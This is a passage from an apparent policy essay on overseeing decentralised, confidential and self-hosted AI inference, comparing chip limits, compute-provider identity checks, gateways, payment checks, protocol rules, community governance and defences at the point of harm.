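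- Software reads the performance counters that H100s already contain. This is the cheapest option and the easiest to cheat, because Nvidia built the counters for debugging.

No working prototype of a purpose-built governance chip existed when Ansari reviewed the research in April. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become widespread. If work started in January 2027, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) favours safeguards in hardware over limits on who may have a model, but notes that older chips would keep running for years with few or no such safeguards.

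Counting calculations works much better for overseeing training than inference. A 300-token phishing email from gpt-oss-120b takes about three trillion calculations, assuming two for each of the 5.1 billion parameters it uses per token. A former US reporting threshold for training runs was 10²⁶ calculations, enough for more than 30 trillion such emails. A meter could reveal a huge training run or a large inference business, but it couldn't reveal one fraudster or distinguish phishing from translation.

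A stricter chip could block any model that lacks an approved signature. This could reach self-hosted models, but it would have serious drawbacks. Whoever issued the signatures could decide which programs other people may run on their own computers, and a new developer might need permission from a rival or a government to release a model. Supporters can answer that the rules need cover only data-centre chips, and that a guarantee processor can confirm compliance without revealing the customer's data. The second point is a reasonable answer on privacy, but limiting the rules to data-centre chips would again exempt laptops.

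Ansari thinks it is enough for tampering with such chips to leave evidence that an inspector could find, as in nuclear inspections. This standard suits chips in a few hundred data centres better than chips in millions of homes.

### At the computing provider

Many people who run large models rent the machines. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have proposed know-your-customer (KYC) rules for companies that rent out computing power. As Ansari describes their proposal, a provider would add up each customer's chip-hours, without looking at the customer's data or code, and raise a warning when the total approached a regulatory threshold. Heim and other co-authors want computing providers to act as intermediaries for regulators more generally, by securing systems, keeping records, verifying claims and enforcing rules.

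A training run of 10²⁶ calculations would take about 70 million hours of H100 time if the chips worked at 40% of their top speed. Someone who rents eight H100s day and night to serve an uncensored model uses 5,760 chip-hours in a 30-day month, about 12,000 times less. A threshold designed to catch a training run of that size would miss this operator, and lowering it enough to catch them would also cover many start-ups and university laboratories.

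A provider that rents out machines could check every customer's identity, not just those above a threshold. This would identify the people running nodes on rented machines and the operators of many confidential services, without anyone reading prompts. It would not identify the people who send requests to those machines. Small providers would find the checks harder to afford, because a $50 check adds little to a million-dollar contract but doubles the price of a $50 rental.

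Customers could split their work among several providers or move it to a country without such rules. Regulators could respond by having providers share records, but this would create a large new database of who rents what. Ansari points to the international rules on money laundering, which took some thirty years to develop across more than 200 jurisdictions and cope with cross-border evasion only because countries built institutions to coordinate them.

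The United States has moved away from this approach. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 provided for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies and set reporting requirements for computing clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s. The government revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress has not passed a replacement. The newer state laws cover the largest model developers, not companies that rent out chips. Export controls introduced in October 2022 still restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but they don't require companies to identify customers who rent chips in the United States.

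### At the gateway

Ansari's September study compared four settings and counted the tools that could serve as the main means of enforcement in each. Platforms that carry other companies' models had the most, with ten, followed by national regulators with seven, international agreements with five and voluntary industry schemes with one. A platform can meter, filter or refuse any request that passes through it in readable form, whatever the model's developer does. Google's cloud service, for instance, checks images that customers send to Claude for suspected child sexual abuse material, in addition to Anthropic's own checks.

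A gateway can use the same powers over a decentralised network that sells through it, and OpenRouter's removal of three providers showed how quickly a gateway can act. It has less control over confidential inference, because it may be unable to read the prompts, and over anonymous customers, because they can return after being refused.

Gateway checks give another company the chance to read private conversations. They can also give a large gateway great power over nodes, since a node it drops may lose most of its customers with no chance to respond. Publishing the reasons for removals and allowing appeals would reduce this second danger.

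Gateway rules are likely to deter people who want convenience. Tornado Cash, for example, lost most of its activity when intermediaries abandoned it, though it later recovered. Some abusers will certainly move to alternatives such as AntSeed or MeshLLM, and the rules would do much less against a small group willing to spend a weekend setting up its own server.

### At the payment

Payment checks need the least new infrastructure, because cryptocurrency exchanges already identify their customers. These checks can lead investigators to a node operator or a buyer of private credits, but not to someone who runs a model at home. Blind-signature tokens would still prevent prompts from being linked to the buyer, though the system could also require a policy stake, a deposit that users forfeit for misuse.

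A payment record doesn't show what someone bought the inference for, so $20 spent on translation looks the same as $20 spent on phishing. Supporters of payment checks can reasonably reply that banks work under the same limit, and that the record becomes useful once a victim or an informant gives investigators a lead. The checks burden people without accepted documents, who may lose access entirely, and small sellers that can't afford a compliance department.

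### At the point of harm

The last place to intervene is where an attacker tries to use a model's output. A bank can delay a suspicious payment, a company can fix a weakness in its software, and a laboratory that makes DNA to order can check a requested sequence against a list of dangerous ones. Because none of them needs to know which model the attacker used or who ran it, defences like these are the only approach that works equally well against all four arrangements.

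This approach might have saved the phishing victim who lost $20,000. Suppose a bank handles a million large payments to new recipients, 500 of them fraudulent. A check that holds 60% of the fraudulent payments and 1% of the honest ones would stop 300 frauds, preventing $6 million in losses if each payment were $20,000. It would also delay about 10,000 honest customers. The bank has to examine its customers' payments, but it already has that information, and nobody has to monitor conversations with an AI.

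The NCSC found that good ordinary security would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen, which supports relying on defence. But the victims hadn't taken such precautions, and AI may let attackers find others like them faster. Relying on defence also shifts the burden of misuse from those who supply the models to those who get attacked, and a village clinic can't afford defences as good as a large company's.

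Defence is least convincing where a single failure could cause a catastrophe such as an epidemic, which can't be reversed the way a bank can refund a customer. Its supporters can answer that growing a pathogen still takes materials, equipment and skill, each of which offers another chance to stop an attack. This holds only if there are checks at those points and attackers can't avoid them by choosing a careless supplier.

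### Where to put the effort

Some people favour tighter control of weights and chips because release is irreversible. If a future open-weight model could help a beginner make a weapon, releasing it by mistake might be far worse than a year's delay. They want developers to test models against retraining and withhold the most dangerous ones, and they want new chips to have built-in limits. Ansari adds that time is short because such limits are practical only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips.

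Opponents of controls on weights also worry about irreversible power, because controls could leave the best models with a few companies and governments. Controls could also shut out independent researchers, who could study DeepSeek R1 closely because its weights were public. They would need international agreement too, since the leading open-weight models are Chinese and an American ban on releasing weights would mostly stop American developers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* goes further and calls restrictions on distribution counterproductive.

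Hu and Rong would put the rules into the protocols that decentralised systems run on. They compare such rules to a motorway's central barrier, which works whether or not a driver knows the traffic laws. Two draft standards for Ethereum illustrate the approach. ERC-8004 sets up public registries of AI agents' identities and reputations, and an unregistered agent can't build a reputation or be found through them. ERC-8183, which Crapis helped to write, holds a payment for an agent's work until an evaluator approves the work. An optional check can block the payment if the agent's reputation is too low.

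An inference network could apply the same idea by paying only nodes whose TEE certificate shows that a particular safety filter is running. Nobody would need to know the operator's name. Hu and Rong set four conditions that any such rule should meet:

- **Legitimacy:** the people who write the rule need proper authority to do so. A vote that a few wealthy token holders dominate may not provide it.
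- **Contestability:** people must be able to challenge and change the rule, for example through upgrades or an expiry date.
- **Transparency:** the network must explain the rule and its trade-offs in ordinary language, as well as publish the code.
- **Non-domination:** no designer, large investor or group of node operators should be able to use the rule to exercise arbitrary power over everyone else.

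These conditions are demanding, and contestability can work against safety. If token holders can correct a filter that blocks questions about overdoses, they can also vote to remove it. Hu and Rong acknowledge that protocol designers could gain too much power and that agents could move to a more permissive blockchain. They reply that regulators would at least deal with a small number of identifiable chip makers and protocol developers instead of countless anonymous operators.

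Their answer is persuasive for networks that want such rules, but a network for uncensored models, such as Dolphin, is unlikely to adopt a safety filter voluntarily. Such rules also work only if access can be withheld. *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (Kassem, Cansiz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a user submits evidence, such as a signature or proof of payment, to a "policy engine" and receives a pass. A "guardian" program then releases the protected data or model only to users with a valid pass. This could work well for a hospital that shares its records, but it can't protect a model that anyone can already download.

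Others accept that capable models will spread and would rather prepare for it. Delphi Digital calls decentralised inference "inevitable" and illustrates the claim with an imagined American ban on a powerful Chinese model. In this scenario, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenRouter refuse to host the model, and Hugging Face eventually removes it, but thousands of copies survive and decentralised networks serve them. Delphi Digital takes no position on whether this would be good.

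The copies would plausibly survive, but the same article gives reasons to doubt that many people would use them through such networks. Most consumers are happy with cheap subscriptions, large companies are unlikely to buy soon, and the networks are too slow for much interactive work. That leaves start-ups and, more speculatively, AI agents as the main users. A ban could therefore keep the model away from most of the public even if it failed to stop a determined criminal.

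Sokhansanj wants the people who build, use and are affected by local AI to govern more of it themselves. National regulators, standards bodies, professional groups and open-source communities would share authority, an arrangement political scientists call polycentric. Therapists might agree on settings for models used near vulnerable patients, and volunteers could watch public software projects for signs that someone is building a dangerous tool. One precedent is an air-quality project in which residents helped decide where to put the sensors and which readings mattered.

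He also proposes legal "safe harbours", which protect people from liability if they take sensible precautions. Ohio already does something similar for companies that suffer a data breach despite reasonable security. A safe harbour might persuade a node operator to register under a real name and run a filter, which would make anonymous operators easier to spot. Critics of cybersecurity safe harbours say they can become blanket immunity for powerful companies.

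Sokhansanj concedes that scattered authorities are hard to coordinate and that bad actors can look for the most lenient one. Community rules will probably be most useful to people who already want to behave responsibly. They offer little protection against someone who wants to cause harm, so this approach depends heavily on the defences around the target.

The table shows what each kind of oversight could reach if somebody put it in place.

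| Mechanism | Self-hosting | Decentralised network | Confidential inference | Anonymous payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards before release | Yes, until someone retrains the model | Yes, until someone retrains the model | Yes, if the operator runs the safer version | Yes, if the provider runs the safer version |
| Limits built into chips | Only on new chips, and only if home computers are covered | Nodes with new chips | The amount of computing, not its purpose | The provider's computing, not the payer |
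| Identity checks by computing providers | Only if the user rents the machine | Operators who rent their machines | Operators who rent their machines | The provider, not the payer |
| Gateway checks | No | Requests sent through the gateway | The account, but often not the prompt | The prompt, but not a lasting account |
| Payment checks | No | Customers and operators who use an exchange | The customer, unless payment is anonymous | The purchase of credits, but not their use |
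| Rules built into a protocol | No | Nodes that join a network with such rules | A filter inside the TEE | Deposits and limits on use |
| Community rules and safe harbours | Users who choose to take part | Operators who choose to take part | Operators who choose to take part | Providers who choose to take part |
| Defences at the point of harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
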